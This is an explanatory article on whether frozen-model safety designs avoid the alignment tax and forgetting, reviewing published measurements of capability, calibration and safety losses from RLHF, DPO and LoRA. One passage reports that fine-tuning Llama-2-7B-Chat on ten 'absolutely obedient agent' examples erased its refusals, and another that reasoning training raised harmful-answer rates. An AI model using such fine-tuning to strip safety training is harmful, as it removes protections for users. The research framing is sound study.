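# Do frozen-base safety designs avoid the alignment tax and forgetting?

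## What are the two designs, and what do alignment tax and forgetting mean?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers who want the model to refuse dangerous requests, or to stop producing abuse and falsehoods, have two broad options. They can train it further, changing the weights so that the model itself produces safer text. Or they can freeze the weights and add something around the model, such as a filter on requests, a small side network or a standing instruction.

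Training on new material can overwrite what a network learned earlier, so a frozen model, whose weights never change, cannot forget anything. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument that fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) may erase pretrained knowledge, and that methods with little or no weight updating preserve it better. People often also claim that a frozen system avoids the "alignment tax", the capability a system loses in becoming safer. Freezing the weights prevents forgetting almost by definition, but whether it also avoids the tax is a separate and harder question.

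### How training changes the model

A developer first pretrains the network by training it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. Many papers call the resulting pretrained model a "base model". It holds a great deal of knowledge, but it only continues the text it receives. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a pretrained model might continue with more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

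Next comes instruction tuning, after which the model answers "Paris". The prediction task stays the same, but the data are requests paired with good answers. Developers usually leave the request out of the loss so that the model learns only to produce the answer. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method became the standard, used roughly 10,000 such examples.

Then people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains a reward model on their choices. This is usually a copy of the instruction-tuned model with a new output layer that produces a single number, the score $r(x,y)$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The standard assumption is that the probability of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

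$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the score to work. The language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective has two parts:

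$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model as it stood at the start. The KL divergence measures how much their output probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. Developers need the penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a model trained too hard to raise its reward ends up producing bad text that scores well. The penalty gives only limited protection against forgetting. According to Lambert, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is most often the instruction-tuned model, so the penalty does nothing to restore what the model may already have lost during instruction tuning. Developers also compute the penalty on answers generated during training, so it doesn't directly protect skills that the training prompts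 never exercise.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) optimises the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It trains directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against those of the starting model.

RLHF and DPO are both forms of preference fine-tuning. A tuned model is one that has been through instruction tuning, preference fine-tuning or both. Training recipes have grown a lot since InstructGPT. Lambert describes 2026 pipelines in which developers train several specialist models and merge their skills into one. These pipelines also rely heavily on reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Safety training is one of many parts of such a pipeline, and its effects end up in the same weights as those of all the other training, so it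 is hard to isolate how much of any lost capability is due to safety training.

### What a frozen design adds

Pan and colleagues sort the external components by when they act: before the model starts generating, while it picks tokens, or after it has finished. Their survey covers methods that need little or no training. "Frozen" is a wider category, because a developer can train the added part as long as the main model stays fixed. Side adapters, small networks that take the main model's internal activations as input, are an example. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (Krishna, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a version built at Apple that has its own trained parameters.

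| Component | What it reads | What it changes | Does it act on every request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input or output filter | The request, the answer or both | Blocks or diverts what it flags | It checks every one but alters only those it flags |
| Side adapter | The main model's internal activations | The scores of possible next tokens; some adapters only classify | Yes, unless a classifier switches it on |
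| Decoding rule | Next-token scores, often with those of a second model or a reward model | Which token comes next | Usually, at every step |
| Activation steering | Internal activations | Those same activations, for instance by adding a fixed vector | Yes, unless a classifier switches it on |
| Correcting model | The request and the finished answer | The wording of the answer | Usually, though it may leave an answer as it was |
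| Prompt | Nothing if the text is fixed; the request if the prompt adapts to it | The text that the model receives | Yes |

The last column matters most because a component that acts on every request can alter answers to questions unrelated to safety, an unwanted change called spillover. Krishna and colleagues make this criticism of alignment training, which modifies behaviour on all inputs, but it applies equally to a steering vector or a cautious system prompt. A filter leaves unflagged requests unchanged, so the damage to ordinary use comes from false positives, which are harmless requests or answers that it treats as harmful.

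### The alignment tax

The term "alignment tax" has never had a settled meaning. Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, separates lost performance from the expense of the alignment work and the delay it causes before release. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) uses "safety tax" to include both lost capability and the complexity of implementing a method. Frozen designs also have burdens beyond lost capability. Krishna and colleagues estimate that a separate filter as large as the main model doubles the computation. For comparing the two designs, it is more useful to define the alignment tax narrowly, as the capability a system loses because someone made it safer or better aligned, measured against the same model before the change.

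According to Leike, alignment imposes a performance tax on a capability if the unaligned model performs at level $Z$ and the aligned model at $Z' < Z$. The tax can also be measured in compute: if the aligned model has to generate two answers and keep the better one to get back to $Z$, the tax is 100%. It can also be negative, since alignment training sometimes raises scores.

A more ambitious definition comes from Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, who complains that researchers use the phrase to mean little more than that some capability went missing. Young represents safety as a direction $v$ in the model's internal activations and the capabilities as a set of directions spanning a subspace $C$. The tax rate is then the squared length of the projection of $v$ onto $C$:

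$$\tau = \lVert P_C\, v \rVert^2, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1$$

At $\tau = 0$, safety and capability are independent, so a developer can raise safety without affecting capability. Young takes $\tau = 1$ to mean that any gain in safety requires a loss of capability. This seems too strong, because squaring removes the sign, so the two rise together if the safety direction and a capability direction coincide. $\tau$ is better understood as a measure of how strongly safety and capability are linked, and its definition assumes that models encode both as straight-line directions. The definition concerns shifts in internal activations and has no term for weights, so it covers steering a frozen model as well as training one.

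Under the plainer definition, too, a system can lose usefulness without any change to its weights. Leike counts OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 as a case of performance tax because it launched with conservative safety measures that made some legitimate uses harder. For a user who could not get a harmless picture, it made no difference whether the obstacle was in the weights or in a check around the model.

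### Forgetting

Forgetting is a narrower notion, and it concerns particular items. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, ask a model the same questions before and after a stage of training. Forgetting $F$ is the share of questions that it got right before and gets wrong after; backward transfer $BT$ is the share that went the other way. Average accuracy records only the difference between them:

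$$F - BT = \text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}$$

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right before training and 80 right afterwards, but ten of the original 80 are now wrong and ten others are now right. Average accuracy is unchanged, but forgetting is 10%. The paper counts forgetting this way because remembering one US president, for example, doesn't make up for forgetting another. It also subtracts the changes between right and wrong answers that guessing would produce. With four options per question, that correction is about 1.3 of the ten lost answers.

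Forgetting can be substantial even when the alignment tax, measured by average scores, is zero, as in the example above. A filter can also impose a tax on a model that has forgotten nothing. Many papers nonetheless treat the two as the same. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025), for instance, treats any loss of general capability in safety training as a form of catastrophic forgetting, the long-standing name for the damage that new training does to old skills.

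There is a further complication, which Harmon and colleagues acknowledge about their own measure. A wrong answer after training may mean that the knowledge is gone, or only that the usual question no longer brings it out. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, give a striking demonstration. They took Llama-2-7B-Chat, a tuned model from Meta that resisted every harmful request in their test, and trained it on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient agent. Its safety score fell from 100% to 0%. Training on ten refusals then brought the score back to about 99%. (What the model "forgot" here was its safety training, which ought to worry anyone who relies on tuned-in safety alone.)

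Zheng and colleagues' controlled experiment is better evidence about knowledge, because they knew exactly what the model had learned. They pretrained a model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to around 10%. To find out whether the facts had survived, they briefly retrained the model on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy recovered to nearly 100% when they did this after the initial drop, and to 96% when they did it at the end of training on the new people. Since the retraining questions did not overlap with the test questions, the answers must still have been in the weights.

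Two later papers suggest that suppression and real loss are separate processes that happen at different speeds. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) also used invented biographies. Recall of some old facts collapsed, partly returned even though those facts never reappeared in training, and then slowly decayed. They propose that early training shifts the internal representations of all old facts in one common direction. This hides the facts but leaves their positions relative to one another mostly intact, and much of this shift later reverses. Smaller changes specific to each fact keep accumulating and cause the permanent damage.

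Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the missing rules (suppression), but they could still interpret text that used them. They lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training. The time to suppression grew with the inverse of the learning rate and the time to loss with its inverse square, so a learning rate ten times smaller would delay suppression tenfold and loss a hundredfold.

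We can't apply these figures directly to RLHF, because the experiments used ordinary supervised training on narrow data, with no reward model or KL penalty. The cleanest ones used invented facts or grammars. But with RLHF too, we can't tell from a lower benchmark score alone whether the model has lost a skill or whether a better prompt or a little retraining would bring it back. This distinction matters less to users than to developers, because a suppressed skill is unavailable until someone restores it.

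### Frozen pretrained or frozen tuned?

All of this leaves open which model the developer froze, and the phrase "frozen base" covers two quite different cases.

URIAL, a prompting method that Lin and colleagues published in 2023, is a frozen design that uses an untuned pretrained model. It puts three worked examples and one system prompt before the user's request. Pan and colleagues report that this performs comparably to fine-tuning. If so, such a system could avoid the drawbacks of tuning altogether.

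The Apple adapters are added to a frozen model, but that model had already been tuned. Krishna and colleagues use Zephyr-7B, which they call their "base model" throughout. They chose it because it had no explicit safety training, which makes sense for isolating the effect of an added safety component. Zephyr's developers had changed its weights after pretraining to make it follow people's intentions, and Lambert lists it among the models that made DPO popular. Anything it forgot during that tuning was lost or suppressed before Apple froze it.

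Tuning made such a system more helpful and imposed its alignment tax before the new component was tested. An experiment that takes the tuned model as its baseline can show that the component adds little or no further tax, but it cannot show that the whole system avoided the tax of tuning. The argument that an unchanged model can forget nothing holds in both cases, but only from the moment of freezing.

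A developer who also wants to avoid the earlier drawback has to freeze the pretrained model, which may replace it with other problems. The model may be hard to use, because it only continues text and users or prompt writers have to work to get a direct answer from it. A filter can block harmless requests even though it never changes the weights. The system may also be less helpful, because a filter can remove a bad answer but cannot write the good one that preference fine-tuning would have taught the model to give.

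## How much capability does preference fine-tuning cost?

Freezing a pretrained model can only avoid the capability loss that tuning would have caused (the alignment tax), so the case for freezing depends on how large that loss is. Published measurements range from a slight gain to losses of more than fifteen points. Much of this spread comes from which models, skills and baselines the researchers chose.

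### The first measurements, 2021 to 2023

The concern dates from 2022, when OpenAI reported that InstructGPT, its version of GPT-3 fine-tuned with RLHF, did worse than the original model on several public benchmarks, including two reading comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP) and a French-to-English translation test. *Speciality vs Generality* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a significant alignment tax. OpenAI reduced the losses, but did not eliminate them, by mixing pretraining text into the RLHF updates, so that the model kept training on ordinary text prediction while it learned to score well with the reward model.

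Anthropic's researchers found that the capability loss depended on model size. In 2021 they aligned models using a long prompt without any training and, as Lin and colleagues note, saw no significant alignment tax. In 2022 they applied RLHF to models with up to 52 billion parameters (weights). The small models got worse on a wide range of tests, while the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models held steady or improved.

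DeepMind's result from the same year agrees with Anthropic's. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) compares Sparrow, a dialogue model trained with reinforcement learning, with the pretrained model Chinchilla, given a dialogue prompt. The tax was negligible on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and there was none on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. This baseline is especially relevant because a prompted Chinchilla is a frozen-base design. However, DeepMind's researchers adapted the test to the dialogue prompt, since most of Sparrow's training had used it and a standard benchmark prompt would have been unfamiliar. Without that change, the results might have shown a tax.

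OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) gave the best-known figures for a large model. On the multiple-choice parts of a set of human exams, the pretrained model averaged 73.7% and the tuned model 74.0%. But tuning made the probabilities the model gave its answers less accurate, which exam scores don't measure. On part of MMLU, the average gap between those probabilities and how often the model was right rose from 0.007 before tuning to 0.074 after.

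The type of test probably matters as much as model size. The largest InstructGPT had 175 billion parameters and still regressed, so size alone doesn't explain these results. InstructGPT regressed on tests that required writing a short answer or a translation in the expected form, while MMLU and the GPT-4 exams only required choosing between given options.

### How the loss grows with the reward

In a later version of their paper, retitled *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin and colleagues tracked the tax as it built up during training. They instruction-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, and then applied preference fine-tuning, mainly by rejection sampling. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and the researchers trained the model on those answers. They tested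 the model along the way.

As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation fell. Lin and colleagues show the losses only as curves. According to a blog post, tianpan.co's *The Alignment Tax* (2026), OpenLLaMA-3B lost 16 points on SQuAD, 17 on DROP and 5.7 on the WMT translation test as the reward went from 0.16 to 0.35. The SQuAD and DROP scores are F1, which measures how far the words of an answer overlap with the correct one, and the WMT score is BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. The blog post's figures are best taken as approximate, since they aren't printed in the paper.

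There is therefore no single tax for a given model. A developer who stops early pays less and gets a lower reward. The same trade-off appeared with DPO and with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind InstructGPT. A heavier KL penalty reduced the loss only partly, as one would expect if the training prompts rarely called for translation. (Averaging the weights from before and after RLHF did better.)

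In the first version of the paper, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Galactica-1.3B, a small science model, on medical multiple-choice questions. They then tested it on other medical questions, common-sense questions and general instruction following. The damage was worse on tasks that differed a lot from the training task, and instruction following, which differed the most, declined significantly. The experiment used ordinary fine-tuning with no reward model, but it may help explain why training on chat would hurt translation.

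The OpenLLaMA losses are real, but they come from a model that is very small by present standards. They are also measured against the instruction-tuned model, so they show only the effect of the preference stage and exclude any capability that instruction tuning had already removed or added. Anyone deciding whether to freeze a pretrained model needs a comparison that starts from that model.

### Counting the answers that changed

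Harmon and colleagues made that comparison on a much larger scale in October 2025. They used 12 public benchmarks to test almost 30 combinations of model and training. They divided the benchmarks into close to 100 subjects, which they grouped into nine types of skill. The training included tuning a pretrained model, further pretraining on code or mathematics, and training either a pretrained or a tuned model on worked reasoning.

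Their counts of forgetting $F$ (answers lost) and backward transfer $BT$ (answers gained) have to allow for guessing, because some of the answers that were right before training were only lucky. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the $k$ options. Wrong guesses are then $k-1$ times as common as lucky ones, so a model with accuracy $\bar a$ owes a share $(1-\bar a)/(k-1)$ of all questions to luck. To estimate how many of those went wrong later, they multiply by the error rate after training:

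$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-\bar a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-\bar a_{\text{post}}), \qquad F_{\text{true}} = \max(F - F_{\text{chance}},\, 0)$$

If accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70% and no question moves from wrong to right, $F$ is 10%. Before training, $0.20/3$, or 6.7%, of questions were answered correctly by luck. Multiplying that by the 30% error rate after training gives 2%, so corrected forgetting is 8%. (The paper's text gives about 6% for this case, which doesn't follow from its own formula.) The correction for backward transfer is the same, so the two corrections cancel when one measure is subtracted from the other.

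The correction is probably too small. It is based on the assumption that lucky guesses are no more likely than other correct answers to be wrong the second time, when they are much more likely to be. Suppose accuracy stays at 80% and the model has forgotten nothing. It is guessing on 26.7% of the questions and gets 6.7% of all questions right by luck. If it guesses again, three-quarters of those lucky answers, or 5% of all questions, will now be wrong. The correction removes only 1.3 percentage points, so the model still appears to have forgotten 3.7% of the questions.

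Real models don't guess afresh each time, and the actual error seems to be smaller. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model in the study, showed 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% backward transfer after further reinforcement learning that the researchers believe left it largely unchanged. A difference of about one percentage point therefore means little for a large model. The threshold for a meaningful difference is probably higher for small models, which guess more.

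### What tuned models lost and gained

The table shows the corrected figures for three pretrained models that their developers tuned. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of questions lost and the second is the percentage gained.

| Type of skill | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 7.0 / 10.8 | 3.7 / 7.5 | 6.9 / 11.2 |
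| Culture | 11.7 / 7.9 | 15.2 / 3.0 | 25.3 / 3.9 |
| Logic | 10.9 / 10.2 | 4.6 / 9.0 | 10.9 / 17.0 |
| Knowledge | 6.8 / 13.3 | 15.3 / 7.7 | 20.6 / 10.8 |
| Language | 8.7 / 7.7 | 8.6 / 8.3 | 10.4 / 8.9 |
| Liberal arts | 8.7 / 7.2 | 5.3 / 4.6 | 7.6 / 9.8 |
| Mathematics | 7.7 / 18.9 | 4.5 / 15.9 | 7.3 / 19.3 |
| Science and technology | 6.5 / 11.4 | 4.4 / 9.5 | 5.9 / 15.1 |
| All | 8.5 / 10.5 | 6.7 / 8.2 | 10.8 / 11.4 |

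All three models gained more than they lost overall, but their answers to between 7% and 11% of the questions went from right to wrong after tuning. These losses are concentrated in culture and knowledge. Llama 3.1 answered about 79% of the culture questions correctly before tuning and got a third of those wrong afterward. All three models gained 16 to 19 points in mathematics.

These groups are narrower than their names suggest. "Culture" consists of two tasks, one on whether a sentence about sport is plausible and one on recommending films. "Knowledge" includes counting objects and answering questions about short stories, alongside two sets of general-knowledge questions. The broad factual subjects from MMLU, such as history, law, medicine and physics, are in the liberal arts and science groups, where gains roughly matched or exceeded losses. The tables therefore show a large and repeated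 loss on a handful of tasks, which isn't enough to conclude that tuning wipes out a model's knowledge of culture. No one has yet established what those tasks have in common.

The mathematics gains should be discounted too, because some of the improvement must come from differences in how the models were prompted. A pretrained model can't reliably follow a bare instruction, so Harmon and colleagues gave pretrained models worked examples to copy and told tuned models to reason step by step. On MMLU, which supplies most of the mathematics questions, the pretrained models answered without reasoning first. Harmon and colleagues attribute much of the gain to tuned models making better use of what they already knew, which still benefits users.

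The way a question is asked can make a model appear to have forgotten something, as well as hide real forgetting. Some models trained heavily on code put their answers inside Python programs, or gave a number where the test required a letter, so the scoring missed correct answers. OpenMath2, a Llama model trained further on mathematics, showed forgetting of 28.8%, the highest in the study. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct showed 21.4%, mainly because it ignored the prompt and sometimes produced random text in several languages. Such a model is worse for a user who needs answers in a fixed form, but its score is weak evidence of what it knows.

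The study also tested models given further training unrelated to alignment. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 lost 7.6% of the questions after further pretraining on code and 12.9% after further pretraining on mathematics, compared with 8.2% after ordinary tuning. Training pretrained models on reasoning had effects similar to those of ordinary tuning, but with larger gains. QwQ-32B, built on the same pretrained model as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen above, lost 5.4% and gained 10.3% overall, with a 22.5% gain in mathematics. Forgetting at this level seems to be a general consequence of further training, not specific to training for safety or human preferences.

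None of these comparisons isolates the effect of preference fine-tuning. The tuned Qwen and Llama models went through both instruction tuning and preference fine-tuning, and were tested only before and after the whole sequence. The results are therefore better evidence about freezing a pretrained model than about how much capability RLHF alone removes.

### Confidence and variety

A benchmark score counts hesitant and confident mistakes the same. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *The Alignment Paradox*. They asked five pretrained models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and their tuned versions, 22,267 short factual questions. The questions came from TriviaQA and PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and works. The models had to answer without being given options.

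In every pair, the tuned model was right less often, by 7.6 to 10.7 percentage points. LLaMA-3.1-8B, for example, fell from 55.3% to 45.6%. Confident errors, which are wrong answers that the model gave an average probability of at least 0.95 per token, rose by a much larger factor than errors overall. They went from 38 to 596 for LLaMA-3.1-8B and from 50 to 1,768 for Qwen3-8B.

Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, suffered accordingly. The usual measure sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

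$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

where $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. This expected calibration error rose from 0.018 to 0.262 in LLaMA-3.1-8B. Its confidence had been within about two percentage points of its accuracy, and was now off by 26. The increase was large in all five pairs, which agrees with the direction of OpenAI's result for GPT-4.

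Part of this increase comes from the chat template, a fixed arrangement of markers that developers wrap around each request to show who is speaking. Huang and colleagues removed the template and gave three tuned models the same bare prompts as the pretrained ones. Confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as before tuning. About half of the increase remained in Mistral-7B, a third in Qwen3-8B and a seventh in LLaMA-3-8B, which doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that the changed weights account for most of it. However, the template has this effect only because of the training, and users nearly always use the model through it.

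Huang and colleagues trace the overconfidence partly to the mathematics of DPO. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The slope of the DPO loss is then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

which is negative for every finite $\Delta$. However far apart the two answers already are, the loss always falls a little if training pushes them further apart, including when the model has no knowledge that would favour either. This proves something about pairs of answers in the training data. That it makes the model overconfident about other facts is a further step, and the evidence for that is experimental.

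The loss of capability seems to depend heavily on how long the model is trained. Huang and colleagues trained an already tuned Mistral-7B with DPO for ten passes over the same data. Its confident errors went from 1,615 before training to 1,630 after one pass and 2,409 after eight. Accuracy fell from 47.6% after the first pass to 43.8% after the eighth. Lin and colleagues found that their own DPO run did best on held-out preference data after a single pass, so a careful developer would have stopped well before the eighth. One run on an instruction-tuned LLaMA showed a clearer effect, with confident errors rising from 102 to 132, while Qwen3-8B showed no runaway growth in confidence.

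Loss of calibration also makes errors harder to catch. A common way to detect them is to sample several answers to a question and treat the model as unreliable if the answers differ in meaning. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.78 at separating right from wrong answers with pretrained models, but 0.51 with tuned models. Huang and colleagues also found that repeated sampling reproduced the same false answer in 68.4% of the tuned models' confident errors. That figure is less informative than it looks, because they had selected errors to which the model gave a very high probability, and such answers are bound to recur.

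Other work has well established the wider loss of variety. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) found that RLHF substantially reduced the variety of a model's answers compared with supervised fine-tuning alone. This may do no harm when a factual question has one right answer, but it is a drawback for someone who wants ten different opening lines for a story, or who relies on repeated attempts at a hard problem differing from one another.

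Components added to a tuned model did little to reduce its overconfidence. Huang and colleagues tested five on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, and the best removed 8.3% of the confident errors while keeping about 97% of the correct answers. Prompting the model to express uncertainty removed 5.6% of the confident errors but kept only 65.2% of the correct answers. A frozen design built on a tuned model inherits the model's overconfidence along with its helpfulness.

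### The size of the tax by model and skill

On multiple-choice tests, the alignment tax on a general-purpose model is now close to zero or negative. The next table shows the share of questions each Qwen model answered correctly before and after tuning, adjusted by Harmon and colleagues for the estimated effect of guessing. The developers of the Coder models had further pretrained them on code before tuning them.

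| Parameters | Qwen2.5, before and after | Qwen2.5-Coder, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 50.2% → 52.7% | 48.2% → 40.4% |
| 7 billion | 58.6% → 62.1% | 57.6% → 54.9% |
| 14 billion | 69.7% → 71.3% | 66.2% → 65.8% |
| 32 billion | 72.3% → 74.3% | 72.2% → 71.2% |

Among the Coder models, the loss shrank from nearly eight points to about one as model size increased, much as Anthropic had found in 2022. The general models gained at every size. Because the prompting differed, gains of two or three points don't prove improvement, but they make a large hidden loss seem unlikely.

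Whether a larger model forgets less depends on the skill. From the smallest general Qwen model to the largest, forgetting fell from 10.9% to 4.6% in logic but rose from 6.8% to 15.3% in the knowledge group. The larger model knew more of the knowledge answers before tuning (69% against 47%), which explains only part of the increase.

The preference stage on its own seems to lower MMLU scores by about a point or two. In Huang and colleagues' test, DPO lowered the score from 62.69% to 61.76%, and Harmon and colleagues cite an earlier result in which instruction tuning followed by DPO lowered it by about 2%. These losses are much smaller than those on OpenLLaMA-3B, where the model was weaker, training steadily raised the reward, and the tests required written answers.

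Unaided recall of facts is the main exception. Both teams tested Llama 3.1 8B before and after tuning. Its score rose slightly on Harmon and colleagues' multiple-choice questions but fell almost ten points on Huang and colleagues' open questions. Seeing the right answer among four options may help the tuned model recall a fact it no longer produces by itself, which would mean that tuning suppressed the fact rather than erased it. The scoring may also exaggerate the gap, because it marks the tuned model wrong when it declines to answer. Neither study settles how much each explanation contributes to the gap.

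The largest model in either comparison has 32 billion parameters, well below the scale of the leading commercial systems. For those systems, the GPT-4 figures from 2023 remain the best-known public comparison. On this evidence, a developer who freezes a large pretrained model would avoid little loss on exam-style questions and would probably forgo some improvement in mathematics. Freezing would avoid losses in recall of obscure facts, calibration and variety of output.

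## How far can fine-tuning cut that loss?

Most of the losses described so far came from training that did little to prevent them. Developers can reduce these losses with several more careful ways of fine-tuning, so the advantage of freezing is only that it avoids the loss careful fine-tuning would still cause. The two approaches have to be compared at equal safety, since any method can preserve skills by barely training the model.

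### Averaging the weights

The cheapest remedy needs no further training. The developer keeps a copy of the model from before RLHF, with weights $\theta_0$, and mixes it with the finished model $\theta$:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin and colleagues compared averaging with early stopping, penalties for changing the weights, low-rank training, and distillation, which penalizes a model for departing from its earlier outputs. Each remedy reduced the damage to OpenLLaMA-3B but gave up some reward. Averaging preserved the most skill for a given reward in nearly every setting. On two of three benchmarks, it also beat replay, which OpenAI had used and which mixes pretraining text into RLHF, even when there was four times as much replayed text as RLHF data. That much text was still only about 0.01% of the pretraining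 corpus.

The paper uses a simplified model to explain why averaging two networks works. Networks trained for related tasks rely on partly different features of the input, and each feature sometimes fails. The average uses both sets of features, which are less likely to fail together. This only helps where the two tasks can share features, which is most plausible in the early layers, because a better representation of words is useful for any task. Averaging only the first 8 of the 26 layers improved both the reward and the other skills.

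Lin and colleagues then gave each third of the network its own value of $\alpha$. On Zephyr-7B, this raised reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9, translation from 36.6 to 37.2, and the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to its own from 8.1% to 9.3%. These gains are small, and without Zephyr's scores before DPO they don't show how much of the tax was removed. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some of it remains. They recommend an average $\alpha$ of 0.2, but by their formula this gives the RLHF weights only a fifth of the mix, which seems too little to keep the full benefit of RLHF. Anyone using the figure would need to check whether $\alpha$ is the share given to the RLHF weights or to the pre-RLHF weights.

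Averaging doesn't always work. Harmon and colleagues averaged three 7-billion-parameter models with the checkpoints they were trained from. Adding even a little of the earlier checkpoint made Qwen2.5-Coder worse and badly damaged OpenThinker3, a reasoning model. An earlier OpenThinker model improved slightly overall but still showed moderate forgetting. Harmon and colleagues suggest two reasons: they merged only two checkpoints, where other work often merges eight or more, and training had moved their models unusually far. The number of checkpoints can't explain why their results differ from those of Lin and colleagues, who also merged only two. The distance is a more plausible reason, since long training on code or reasoning probably changes the weights much more than a short round of RLHF. If so, averaging suits preference fine-tuning better than the long code and reasoning training that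 now accompanies it.

### Low-rank updates and the "safety tax"

Another approach restricts the change while training is still under way. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns a correction made from two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + c\,BA$$

where $c$ is a constant and the rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and of rows in $A$. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, ordinary training can change 25 million numbers independently. A rank-1 correction has 10,000. LoRA still alters what the main model computes, unlike a filter or a side adapter, and the developer can add the correction into $W$ afterwards.

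LoRA is central to a dispute about reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models built on the same tuned Qwen model. Reasoning training had made these models more willing to answer harmful questions. The researchers trained all the weights for five passes over 1,000 safety examples, using two versions of the data. DirectRefusal paired harmful questions with a short fixed thought and a refusal, while SafeChain contained long reasoning about each harmful question.

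The table shows accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the percentage of 1,000 harmful questions that drew a harmful answer.

| Model | GPQA: before → DirectRefusal / SafeChain | Harmful answers: before → DirectRefusal / SafeChain |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6 → 35.4 / 51.5 | 60.4 → 0.8 / 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 55.6 → 40.4 / 54.6 | 50.7 → 6.3 / 42.1 |
| LIMO-32B | 49.5 → 34.9 / 41.4 | 29.5 → 1.2 / 30.5 |

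About ten minutes of DirectRefusal training on eight GPUs cut s1.1's average across GPQA and two mathematics tests from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% the Qwen model had averaged before any reasoning training. SafeChain cut s1.1's average only to 56.3% but left far more harmful answers. LIMO lost eight points on GPQA with SafeChain and became no safer. Huang, Hu and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training.

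Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) replied in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* that the loss came from training all the weights. They used the same DirectRefusal data on three DeepSeek reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Training all the weights again made the models safer but worse at reasoning. Rank-1 LoRA, applied only to the feed-forward layers, made them about as safe as full training did and kept their mathematics, science and coding scores close to those of the original models. They measured safety mainly with StrongREJECT, a set of 310 requests that violate typical usage policies, and found the same pattern on a second set of harmful questions.

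The reply reports its scores only in plots, so there is no LoRA figure to compare with the fall from 63.4% to 32.5%. Xue and Mirzasoleiman describe slight drops for the 14-billion-parameter model on coding and for the 8-billion-parameter model on a mathematics test, while the 7-billion-parameter model improved. They acknowledge a small remaining gap in an appendix. They did not test jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) or any model as large as those in *Safety Tax*.

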